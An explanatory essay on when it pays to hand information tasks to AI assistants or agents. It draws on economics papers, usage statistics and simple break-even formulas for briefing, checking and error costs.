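# AI assistants for work between web search and hired professionals: which tasks they can take over, and what they do to productivity

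## Work too large for a search and too small to hire for

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and produces text, tables or code on request. It is built on a language model, software that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, according to the company's *From asking to doing* (2026). Many of them use it for intermediate tasks, meaning information work that takes more than a few web searches but that they would not normally pay a professional to do.

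Choosing between four home insurance policies is an example of work that is too large for a search and too small to hire for. A search finds the policy documents and some comparison sites, but the difference that matters may be an exclusion deep in one policy, and no web page compares that clause with the other three policies for this particular house. An adviser who charges by the hour could make the comparison, but the fee might cancel out the saving.

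A physiotherapist might want to know what thirty papers found about one exercise for tendon pain. A search engine can list the papers in a second, but reading them would take a week of evenings. Hiring someone qualified to read them would cost a week's wages, which is hard to justify when the answer will change only a handful of appointments.

The treasurer of a sports club has a membership list of 900 rows in which some people appear more than once under different spellings. A web search brings up instructions for deleting duplicates, but they fail because the duplicates are not identical. A freelancer could fix the list in an hour, but the treasurer would first have to find one, explain which rows are families at one address, and give a stranger the members' phone numbers.

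Another example is a patient who has a twelve-minute appointment with a specialist next week and wants to prepare the right questions. Many web pages explain the condition, but they don't cover this patient's combination of test results and medicines, and almost nobody hires another doctor to prepare for an appointment.

### The border with search and the border with hiring

A search engine returns pages, but the user still has to read them, compare them and draw a conclusion. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on AI in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the example of an economist writing a paper. With Google Scholar, the economist gets articles and does all the thinking about them. An AI system can summarise the articles, but only the ones the economist uploads. Google's Deep Research takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches the web, evaluates what it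 finds, searches again and assembles a report, without needing anyone to approve the steps in between.

Deep Research is an agent, meaning an assistant that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, files and code, before it returns a result. Deep research tools are agents that search, read many sources and return a report with citations. They do much of the reading that people do themselves when they use a search engine. They have no information about what the person already owns, fears or can afford unless somebody supplies it.

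An older theory helps explain the boundary between this work and work people hire for. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs beyond the purchase price. Economists call these transaction costs, and Shahidi and colleagues list the usual ones as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies. Coase used them to explain how organisations take shape, including what a firm makes for itself and what it buys.

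The same reasoning applies to the treasurer with the spreadsheet, because most of the work of hiring someone takes almost as long for a small job as for a large one. Suppose finding a freelancer, explaining the job, agreeing a price and checking the result take two hours of the customer's time. That adds 5% to a forty-hour job, but on a one-hour job the customer spends two hours to save one, and would lose time even if the freelancer charged nothing. The customer also has to wait until the freelancer is available.

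An AI assistant removes most of the finding, bargaining and waiting involved in hiring someone. The person still has to spend time on briefing, which means explaining the task well enough for someone or something else to do it, and on checking whether the result can be used. Anyone can roughly estimate in advance whether briefing and checking will take less time than the assistant saves.

Some tasks are harder to explain to an assistant than others. Shahidi and colleagues compare a person selling a home, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with a person buying one, who cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and many other things, some of which the buyer could not put into words. They expect people to delegate sooner where preferences are simple. This prediction comes from theory, not usage data, but it fits the examples above. The treasurer can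 describe a clean list in two sentences, while the insurance customer may discover only on reading a draft comparison that the deductible matters more than the premium.

### Why open-ended questions resist delegation

In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the non-profit research organisation Ought, described a difficulty with checking answers. Suppose a person who wears glasses is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery and can consult many experts, human or machine. The experts do not care about the person and aim only for the highest score or payment the person will give their answer. Stuhlmüller asked whether the person could set up incentives and procedures that would make these experts as helpful as one who did care.

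Some tasks have results that anyone can check, such as who won a game of Go, whether revenue went up, or whether a customer bought the book. Stuhlmüller contrasts these with designing a great board game or finding a book that will help someone, where working out what success would mean is most of the job. For such open-ended questions, the usual ways of checking an answer all fail. Waiting to see doesn't work, because the result may take ten years to appear and still be hard to interpret. Judging the expert's reasoning requires knowledge the person lacks, which is why they asked an expert. "No, the risks outweigh the benefits" and "yes, it pays for itself within ten years" look equally good to somebody who knows nothing about eyes.

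Stuhlmüller's proposed solution, factored evaluation, was to break the question into pieces small enough to check. A layperson who cannot grade an answer to "Should I have the surgery?" can still check an answer to "Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?" by opening the trial. Good answers to many such questions then help in judging the larger one.

Ought tested the idea on people. In the version it described in 2019, a judge could read at most 650 characters of a longer text, such as a music review, and had to choose between two answers about it. One came from an honest expert who had read the whole text and the other from an expert trying to deceive. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest reply. Nobody could falsify a quotation. Ought reported that it had not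 yet shown the method to work reliably. In an extreme case with 42 sub-questions, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question.

Ought wrote in 2019 that AI could help only with tasks that have clear metrics or fast feedback. That claim is dated, since assistants now produce an answer to the laser surgery question in seconds. But Stuhlmüller assumed that somebody could produce good answers and worried about how the asker would recognise one, a problem that fluent answers don't solve. Ought's trouble with ever-growing chains of sub-questions also suggests that thorough checking can take more effort than the answer is worth. But Ought pointed out that evaluating is often far easier than doing, as with a finished Sudoku, though this depends on the task. The treasurer can count rows and look up ten members, while the patient has no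 equivalent test for a list of questions to put to a specialist.

### Could a free human do it?

In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, an essay from the time of the 2024 models, Gwern suspects that when people get little out of an AI assistant, the problem is the work they have for it, though they tend to blame the assistant. Gwern's test is whether you could give the same job to a human who worked for free. To make the comparison fair, the human has amnesia and can communicate with you only by email. If such a person would be no use to you, the machine's lack of intelligence cannot be the explanation. Anyone who struggles to spend $1,000 a month usefully on AI could spend the same amount on a remote human assistant and see whether it saves any time. Some companies that supply human assistants make new clients take a short course in how to use one.

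Gwern's own example was a short essay on why cats bite while someone is petting them. It took an hour or two to write, and Gwern valued it at perhaps $100. Several models contributed less than 5% of that value. They seemed to know all the facts in the essay, but they lacked Gwern's notes, the earlier essays on cats, the house style, and a way to insert the text in the right place on the website. Gwern had about ten one-sentence ideas like this a month and would have paid $100 for a system that turned one into an edit ready for approval, but actually spent about $50 a month.

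Some of those obstacles have since become smaller. In *The boring case for AI*, the economist Claes Backman describes organising a conference with Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that can read the files in a folder. When he asked for a budget, the agent included a keynote speaker's flight from the United States. That information was already in the folder, so Backman did not have to repeat it. A job that fails Gwern's test by email can therefore still succeed with an agent that has the right files.

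The test also assumes that a free human is the most convenient helper possible, which is doubtful for small or embarrassing matters. In a year of ChatGPT conversations collected for Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, about one in eight conversations around 5 and 6 in the morning was about health, the highest share of the day. Few people would email a human assistant, paid or unpaid, about a symptom at that hour. Someone who fails Gwern's test will probably get little from AI on large jobs, but may still get something from it on jobs too brief or private to send to anybody.

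### Tasks that nobody did before

A second reply is that a list of the tasks people would hand over today leaves out the ones they gave up on long ago. Backman used Claude Code for chores such as reformatting a CV for a grant agency and drafting a data management plan, which Backman knew little about. But Backman also began doing new things. A paper on housing returns across the income distribution now has an interactive web page where readers can change the make-up of a portfolio and see how the gap in returns changes. Five years ago that would have been a figure in an appendix, because almost no economist thought such a page was worth the trouble, even though the technology to build it existed.

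Backman compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which total coal consumption rose after steam engines began to use coal more efficiently. Shahidi and colleagues likewise think that projects people would never have attempted may matter more than the replacement of human helpers with programs. Their examples include creating custom software for one person's needs, and working out what is wrong with a sink, finding the parts and booking someone to fit them.

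This weakens Gwern's test but doesn't overturn it. Backman switched from Word to a plain text format and rebuilt a personal website so that the program could edit both, which is the kind of reorganisation Gwern said would have to come first. Making an interactive page is also a new task, so it doesn't save time. It takes hours Backman used to spend on something else, so its value depends on what readers get from it. The essay measures neither the hours nor the benefit to readers.

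Some larger-scale evidence suggests that people are taking on unfamiliar work. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that 16.8% of work-related messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. The figure was 43.5% when OpenAI excluded activities common to most jobs, such as writing, summarising and scheduling. These tasks were new to the person asking, but a colleague or a paid freelancer may have done them before.

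### What people use assistants for

The most complete records of use cover ChatGPT and come from its maker, OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of conversations automatically, so no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Non-work use rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Work messages also grew, but more slowly.

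OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting the program to produce an output or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study, classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, while asking remained the largest category in private use. The distinction matters for judging whether the tool helped, because doing yields a draft or a table that a person would otherwise have had to make, whereas asking helps only if the person then understands or decides something better.

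Newer figures, based on a million messages a month, came out in October 2026. Rijo (2026) analyzed them in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found large shifts.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
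| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026), which draws on the same release, reports that about one message in five is now a request to look something up, roughly the same share as writing. OpenAI recalculated the earlier months for that release, so the new series does not continue the one in the 2025 paper. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) gives the non-work share as 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026.

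The figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Some of the missing programming has probably moved to them, so the figures don't show that people are giving up on assistants for work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. It also reports a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who requested at least one task that the researchers estimated would take an experienced human more than eight hours. The rise in requests doesn't establish that Codex completed those tasks well.

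Much of the work that people still bring to consumer ChatGPT calls for judgement. According to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, making decisions was the most common work use in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests, and requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These are Stuhlmüller's open-ended questions, whose answers are the hardest to check.

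The Rutgers University project analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations without relying on OpenAI's classifiers. An opt-in panel in the United States shared the conversations, which date from July 2025 to June 2026. Health and medicine was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2%. In four in five health conversations the person asked a question, and in 6% they wanted ChatGPT to write or produce something. Another 7.8% of all conversations touched on politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from other users. Still, a good deal of private use concerns questions that a doctor, an accountant or a lawyer might otherwise have answered, or that would have gone unanswered.

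### From use to benefit

A randomised trial can test whether an assistant saves people time. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ on average only in whether they have it. An assistant's popularity does not show whether it saves time, and neither does comparing people who use one with people who do not. Chatterji and colleagues found that work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professional jobs, who would probably have done well anyway.

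Such a trial should measure productivity, meaning output of a given quality per hour of human time, including time spent on briefing and checking. Finishing a task faster is a gain only if quality holds and the person uses the time saved. People sometimes accept a slightly worse decision for much less effort, which may be sensible when choosing a gas grill, but a trial that records only speed will miss the loss of quality.

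Intermediate tasks range from finding a single fact to producing a finished product. The closer a task is to a finished product, the more of the work the person hands over and the less they see of how the result was made, so the way they check it also changes.

| Kind of task | Example | What comes back | How the person can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up and comparing facts | Which of four policies covers a slow leak | A short answer or comparison table | Open the source of each fact |
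| Gathering and summarising many sources | What thirty papers found about one exercise | A report with citations | Read a sample of the sources and look for missing ones |
| Analysis and drafting outside one's own specialism | Cleaning a membership list, drafting a data management plan | A table, a calculation or a text | Test known cases, or ask someone who knows the field |
| Household tasks and questions usually put to a professional | Preparing for a specialist's appointment | Advice for one person's circumstances | Ask the professional, or wait for the outcome |
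| Handing a whole piece of work to an agent | Planning a conference from a folder of files | A finished deliverable | Inspect the product and what the agent did to make it |

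## How to decide whether to hand a task to an assistant

The decision depends on estimates of what the person would do without an assistant, how long it takes to brief the assistant and check its result, and how likely that result is to be usable. Rough estimates are enough unless the choice is close, in which case a little arithmetic shows which estimate needs more thought.

### Step 1: Ask what would happen otherwise

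Without an assistant, a person can do the task themselves, pay someone to do it, or leave it undone. The gain from an assistant depends on which of these the person would have chosen.

The treasurer with the messy membership list would have spent two hours cleaning it, so a usable result saves two hours. The physiotherapist would never have spent a week of evenings reading thirty papers, so an assistant that summarises them in ten minutes does not save a week. The physiotherapist gains the answer, which is worth as much time as it would make sense to give up to get it. That might be an hour.

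A freelancer's fee can also be converted into time. For someone who values an hour at $30, a $60 fee is equivalent to two hours. Finding the freelancer and explaining the job takes perhaps another hour.

### Step 2: Estimate the costs and the chance of success

Four letters are enough for the basic calculation, with all times in minutes:

- H is the time the person would need to do the task alone.
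- b is the briefing cost.
- c is the checking cost.
- p is the chance that the result is usable.

Suppose the person will do the job by hand if the assistant's result is no good. Briefing and checking cost b + c whatever happens. With probability 1 − p the result fails and the person spends H as well, so the expected time is

b + c + (1 − p)H.

Doing the job by hand from the start takes H. The assistant therefore saves time on average when b + c + (1 − p)H is less than H, which simplifies to

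p > (b + c) / H.

If the treasurer needs 5 minutes to brief the assistant and 15 to check the new list, the assistant must succeed more than one time in six (20/120) to save time on average. An assistant that succeeded one time in five would save an average of 4 minutes. At a 70% chance of success, the expected saving is 0.7 × 120 − 20, or 64 minutes.

If briefing and checking still take 20 minutes, delegating a ten-minute task never saves time, even with a perfect assistant. The formula gives a required chance of success of 20/10, or 200%, which is impossible. Short tasks are worth delegating only when briefing and checking take less time too. If a question takes half a minute to type and a minute to check against its source, the required chance for a ten-minute task falls to 15%.

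The calculation changes when the person would otherwise leave the task undone. Let V be the value of a finished result, in minutes the person would give up for it. A failed attempt then costs b + c and nothing more, while a successful one brings V, so the attempt is worthwhile when

pV > b + c.

If it takes 20 minutes to brief an assistant and check its work, handing over a task whose result is worth an hour of your time makes sense only if the chance of success is at least one in three. For a result worth 25 minutes, the chance must be at least 80%. A result worth 15 minutes doesn't justify the 20 minutes even if success is certain.

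An assistant is worth trying on any task when pA is greater than b + c, where p is the chance of success and A is the smallest of three numbers: the time to do the task alone, the full cost of hiring someone, and the value of having it done. Suppose a job would take two hours by hand but is worth only 25 minutes, and b + c is 20 minutes. The chance of success must be above 80% (20/25). Setting A to two hours would put the requirement at only one in six (20/120), which is too low because nobody would spend two hours on that job.

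The person can also respond to a failure by asking again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, getting a usable result takes 1/p attempts on average, for an average total time of (b + c)/p. This is less than H under the same condition as before, but it saves more time than doing the task by hand after one failure. At p = 0.5, the treasurer would spend an average of 40 minutes if she kept asking until the list was right, compared with 80 minutes if she asked once and did the work by hand when that failed. However, attempts are seldom independent. If the assistant failed because nobody told it which members share an address, it will probably keep failing until somebody tells it.

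### Step 3: Allow for errors that pass the check

People sometimes accept wrong results, although the discussion so far has assumed that checking separates good results from bad ones perfectly. Some of these errors would escape any reasonable check. Others are cases of overreliance, in which the person accepts a wrong answer they could have caught.

Let p now stand for the chance that the person accepts the result, q for the chance that the person accepts it and it contains a serious error, and L for the loss the error causes. The expected gain on a task the person would otherwise do alone becomes

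pH − b − c − qL.

If the insurance customer would need two hours to do the comparison by hand, with the same overhead as before and a 70% chance of accepting the assistant's work, the expected gain without hidden errors is 64 minutes. Suppose a missed exclusion would cost $2,000, which is 4,000 minutes at $30 an hour. The gain disappears once q, the chance of such an error, reaches 64/4,000, or 1.6%. At 3%, using the assistant loses the customer 56 minutes on average.

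If a duplicate remains after the treasurer's clean-up, one member gets two newsletters. If fixing that takes 20 minutes, even a 30% chance of the error adds only 6 minutes on average. Whether an assistant is a good choice therefore depends on the task as well as the error rate.

People make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to include them. If the customer working alone would miss the exclusion 2% of the time, the assistant can have a hidden error rate of up to 3% before it becomes the worse choice. (The allowance is p times the person's own error rate, 1.4 percentage points here, because the customer still does the work by hand when the result fails the check.)

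The size of L also determines how long to spend on checking. Suppose another 15 minutes of checking would cut q from 3% to 1%, and that the person can immediately correct any error it reveals. For the insurance customer, this turns an expected loss of 56 minutes into an expected gain of 9. For the treasurer, the extra checking would take 15 minutes and save less than a minute of expected trouble. More checking is worthwhile as long as each extra minute removes more than a minute of expected loss.

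In practice, q is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because people do not notice the errors they miss. It is easier to calculate the break-even value, 1.6% in this case, and judge whether one's own check is that good.

### Mollick's rule

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a similar rule in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, January 2026). Of its three variables, Human Baseline Time is H and Probability of Success is p. The third, AI Process Time, is the time it takes to request, wait for and evaluate a result, or b + c plus any waiting. Waiting should count only if the person can do nothing else in the meantime.

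Mollick's first example is a one-hour task whose result takes half an hour to check. He would delegate it only if success is very likely. But by the break-even formula, delegating saves time on average if the chance of success is above 50%, ignoring the time to write the request. Mollick's caution still makes sense for someone who dislikes risk, since a 60% chance of success saves only 6 minutes on average and a failure adds 30 minutes.

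The second example uses GDPval, an OpenAI test in which expert judges compared work by AI models with work by experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking a result took an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models tied with or beat the professionals 72% of the time. Mollick calculates from these figures that using the AI saves an average of three hours per task. The formula gives 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about four hours, before subtracting the time spent writing the request. Mollick does not state that time, but about an hour would explain the difference.

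The 72% rate of wins and ties is also not quite the same as p, because a report can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough for a sports club, and one that ties with an expert's may still need changes. The hour of checking came from experts in the field. A reader with 20 years of experience running software infrastructure commented on One Useful Thing that they find errors in that area within seconds but take far longer to evaluate marketing copy. For such a person, both H and c are larger outside their specialty, so the decision depends on whether checking time grows faster than the time to do the work.

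Mollick suggests three ways to improve the odds: give better instructions, get better at evaluating and giving feedback, and make results easier to evaluate. A good brief covers

- what the person wants to achieve and why,
- where the assistant's authority ends,
- what a finished result looks like,
- which outputs the person needs, including any along the way,
- what the assistant should check before it reports that it has finished.

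Many professions already have documents for delegating work, such as a film director's shot list or the US Marines' five-paragraph order, and Mollick reports that they work well as instructions for an AI.

By the break-even formula, an extra minute of briefing saves time overall if it raises p, the chance of success, by more than 1/H, where H is the length of the task in minutes. Ten more minutes must therefore raise the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points on a two-hour task, but only by about 2.4 points on a seven-hour task. This makes a careful brief worthwhile for long tasks, while a quick question is usually better asked without much preparation.

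A task also needs more briefing when the person is particular about the result. Mollick got a complete illustrated adventure game from a single request because any enjoyable game would do, though one reader reported getting stuck at a well that seemed to be broken. The insurance customer has to explain more because the answer must apply to one particular house. Another reader objected that the rule treats briefing and evaluating only as added work, although explaining a plan to someone often improves it. The objection is fair when people are still working out what they want, because writing the brief can teach them something useful even if the assistant then fails.

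### Which questions an assistant is likely to answer well

The formulas need a value for p, and a person who has never tried a kind of task has little to base it on. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), a paper on large language models by the economist Tom Cunningham, offers a way to guess. Cunningham treats a chatbot as an easy way to get knowledge that other people have already written down. In the simplest version of the model, a person consults the chatbot if and only if the chatbot can answer the question and the person can't. The best questions to ask are therefore those the person can't answer but someone else has already answered in writing.

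Most questions are only partly new, so Cunningham also develops a version in which each question is a list of features. Every feature has an unknown weight, and the correct answer is the weighted sum. People and chatbots estimate the weights from questions they have seen before. If all weights are equally uncertain at the start, the expected squared error on a new question is

σ² × ‖(I − P)q‖².

Here q is the new question written as a list of numbers (not the error rate above), and σ² measures how uncertain each weight is at the start. P picks out the part of the question that past experience covers, so (I − P)q is the unfamiliar part. The error grows with the square of that part's size. Consulting the chatbot helps when it has learned some of what is unfamiliar to the person.

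Suppose a repair bill is the price of a part plus a local plumber's charge for labour. The chatbot has learned the price of the part from catalogues, and the homeowner knows the plumber's charge from last year. Each of them alone would be wrong about the total, but together they can work it out exactly. Cunningham derives three cases from this reasoning:

| Who has relevant information the other lacks? | Best choice |
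|---|---|
| Only the person | Answer without the chatbot |
| Only the chatbot | Use its answer as it stands |
| Both | Ask the chatbot, then adjust the answer |

The insurance question belongs in the last row. An assistant has learned what exclusion clauses usually mean, and the customer knows that the house has old pipes. The customer can mention the pipes in the brief or adjust the answer afterwards.

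We would therefore expect novices to consult chatbots more than experts do, because more questions are new to them. People should also use them most outside their own field; a doctor, for example, would ask more legal questions than medical ones. Use should be higher for popular programming languages than for a company's private language, and higher for common cars and computers than for custom equipment. OpenAI's finding that many work messages concern tasks from other occupations is consistent with these predictions, though it does not show that the answers were right.

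Cunningham also expects chatbots to shift some advice from the market into home production, the unpaid work that people do for themselves. If a tenant writes a letter to the landlord with an assistant instead of paying a lawyer $200 for it, GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, no longer includes that $200. Measured GDP therefore falls unless the lawyer finds other paid work for that hour, even if the tenant is better off. If people earn different amounts only because they know different things, chatbots should raise average wages, lower the highest ones and reduce trade.

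The theory is about who has the most to learn, but those people may not be able to use an answer safely. A lawyer with a medical question gains more from a correct answer than a doctor would, but is also less likely to notice a wrong one, so both V and q in step 3 are higher. Novices therefore gain most where mistakes do little harm, or where they can check an answer without knowing the field.

Cunningham admits that the theory does not fit some uses. For example, a person who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list knows how to do it and only wants to save time. Much of the treasurer's job is like this. The theory also measures benefit by how accurate an answer is, so deciding whether a time-saving task is worth handing over requires the formula in step 2.

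It is more useful to ask whether an assistant can find the answer, or work it out, from material it can reach than to ask whether somebody has documented it. An agent that searches the web can now use a document published this morning, and one that can open a folder can use facts that were never public. An agent that runs code can find the duplicates in a membership list even if nobody has written down which rows they are.

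Assistants also produce results that nobody knew before. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes systems that share existing knowledge from systems that developers train against the real world, for example by rewarding a program only if it runs faster. One of its examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a more efficient way to schedule work in the company's data centres. The difference affects how many times to ask. One query is enough to learn what an expert would say about a documented question, but on an unsolved problem, much more computing can keep improving the result. Most intermediate tasks are closer to documented questions, so a person who gets a poor answer should usually supply new information instead of repeating the question.

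The supply of documented answers may not last either. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a theoretical economy in which AI advice becomes so accurate that people stop learning for themselves, and general knowledge eventually disappears. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a research summary from the Stone Center, adds that public knowledge would erode even if AI contributed new insights, unless that contribution was very strong. It cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as suggestive evidence.

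### Conversation or agent

Someone who has decided to use AI must still choose between asking a conversational assistant one question at a time and handing the whole job to an agent. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a paper by researchers at Harvard and at Perplexity, which sells both kinds of product, gives a simple model of this choice. A task consists of s steps, such as a lookup or a calculation. Each way of working has a fixed cost f per task and a further cost m per step, so the total cost is

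f + m × s.

An agent has the higher fixed cost, because the person must specify the whole job and review the whole result. It has the lower cost per step, because the person no longer has to read each reply, decide what to do next and carry it out. The agent is cheaper when

f(agent) + m(agent) × s < f(conversation) + m(conversation) × s.

Collecting the terms in s gives the threshold above which the agent wins:

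s* = (f(agent) − f(conversation)) / (m(conversation) − m(agent)).

In the researchers' numerical example, the agent has a fixed cost of 18 plus 1 per step, and the conversation has a fixed cost of 1 plus 17 per step. The total costs are equal at 17/16 steps, so a one-step task stays in the conversation and anything longer goes to the agent.

From Perplexity's usage data, the researchers estimate that each step of a task takes 0.46 minutes with the agent and 2.66 with the conversational product, though the second figure depends on how long they assumed a person would need for each action. Suppose, for illustration, that asking the conversational product a question takes a fixed 2 minutes, and that briefing the agent and checking its work takes 13. The agent then adds 11 minutes of fixed time but saves 2.2 minutes per step, so it is faster for tasks of more than five steps. If its work needs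 another 11 minutes of checking, the threshold doubles to ten steps.

The assumption that agents take more effort to use, regardless of the task's size, seems sound. When the same people brought nearly identical tasks to both products, they typed a median of 652 characters per session to the agent and 448 to the conversational product. These counts leave out the effort of checking the output, which probably makes the real difference larger.

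A weaker assumption is that tasks with more steps are worth at least as much as tasks with fewer. Reformatting 300 references takes many steps but may be worth far less than checking whether two medicines interact, which takes one. The researchers' conclusion that agents bring more valuable tasks within reach depends on this assumption, though the threshold does not. In their example, a person with a budget of 87 can complete tasks worth 120 without the agent and 340 with it. Most of the increase comes from one ten-step task worth 200. If that task were worth 25, the increase would shrink from 220 to 45, and the task would use 28 of the budget, more than it was worth. The researchers could not test the assumption because their data do not include what a task was worth to the user.

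They also assume that an unfinished task has no value, which is too pessimistic for many intermediate tasks. A comparison that covers three of four insurance policies is still useful, and so is a summary that covers 25 of 30 papers.

The assumption that matters most is that every attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result, so the person checking it rejects it and starts again. A 20-step task then succeeds 67% of the time, and a 100-step task only 13%. The expected cost of a usable result is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. The table uses the same illustrative costs as before and assumes that a person working with the assistant in conversation corrects errors along the way.

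| Steps | Conversation (minutes) | Agent that never fails (minutes) | Agent with 98% success per step (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 | 18 | 22 |
| 20 | 55 | 22 | 33 |
| 50 | 135 | 36 | 99 |
| 100 | 268 | 59 | 445 |

If every step is certain to succeed, the agent's advantage keeps growing with the length of the task. With 98% success per step, the agent is cheaper only between 6 and about 70 steps. The upper limit is sensitive to reliability. At 99.9% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. Real agents also find and repair some of their own mistakes, and a person can often fix one bad step without starting again, so results in practice are better than the table suggests. The table still shows why a long job may need a checkpoint in the middle.

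### Why neighbouring steps belong together

Checkpoints have a price, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyse. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask an AI to do the fetching, the analysis and the drafting separately and check each result. Or the AI could do all three in a row, with a check only on the finished draft. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. Its expected cost is

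time to brief and check the last step / product of the success chances of all steps.

Every added step lowers the chance that the whole chain works, but it does not add another check. As a result it can make sense to give the AI a step that the person does better. In one of their examples a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt, including the check | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone |
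|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4. But if the AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The AI is bad at step 2, and giving it only steps 2 and 3 would add 10.4 to save 6. Including step 2 is worthwhile because it connects step 3 to step 1, where the AI is reliable and a person is slow. Giving the AI both earlier steps adds about 11 and saves 31.

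The result depends on the person being able to judge the whole chain by its final product. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining can still be worthwhile when longer chains take longer to check, provided the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately. In this example, the final check could take 9 instead of 4 before separate handling became faster. An error that leaves no trace in the final product is more serious, because the person will accept the result. q should account for such errors, which have more places to occur in a long chain.

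The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. When the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand has the lowest cost, 28. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, a single check covers both and the cost falls to about 24. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over the research, slides and examples together, while a tutor needs the same kinds of material in small pieces between exchanges with a student.

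Usage data fit this reasoning. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of work tasks with records of what people do with Anthropic's AI models. They ordered the tasks using practitioners' descriptions of business processes and, for whole occupations, a language model. The steps people give to AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps, people are also more likely to give AI the ones whose neighbouring steps they give it too. The data don't measure how much time anyone saved.

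People can often rearrange a task to take advantage of this. The treasurer could first decide which members share an address on purpose, which of two phone numbers to keep and how to write street names. The assistant can then merge the duplicates, standardise the addresses and format the list in one go, which is quicker than stopping at every doubtful pair of names to ask whether they are one person or two relatives. The treasurer can't tell from the final list alone whether a real member is missing, so they should also ask for a list of every row the assistant merged or deleted.

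## Looking up and comparing facts

The smallest intermediate tasks end in a single fact or choice, such as whether a home insurance policy covers a slow leak, which of two cars holds more luggage, or when a club's committee agreed to raise the membership fee. Each takes a few minutes by hand, so an assistant can save at most that. The saving disappears if the person has to repeat the search to check the answer.

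### From a list of pages to one answer

People comparing two cars with a search engine often look up one vehicle and one measurement at a time, according to search records in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). They find the length of the first car, then its cargo space, do the same for the second, and work out the comparison themselves. They also see which website each figure comes from and whether two websites give different figures.

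An assistant with web access takes the whole question at once. It typically works in four steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. It opens some of the pages that come back.
3. It picks out the passages that seem to contain the answer.
4. It writes a reply, often with links to the pages.

Each step can go wrong. The assistant may search for the wrong model year, open an outdated page, copy a figure from the wrong row of a table, or compare two figures that measure different things. Someone reading the pages may notice the mistake because they can see the year and the table heading, but in the finished reply a wrong figure looks like a right one. An assistant can also skip the first three steps and answer from what its model learned in training, which leaves no page to check.

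### Choosing between two cars

In the spring of 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues tested how this affects decisions. They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant played the owner of a delivery business and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length with the seats folded down.

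Each participant was randomly assigned one of two tools. One was a conventional search engine based on Microsoft's Bing. The other ran on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers, and answered in ordinary language without citing sources. The first four choices were between popular vehicles that the AI tool usually got right. The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made it look smaller than the other vehicle when it was actually roomier.

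| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
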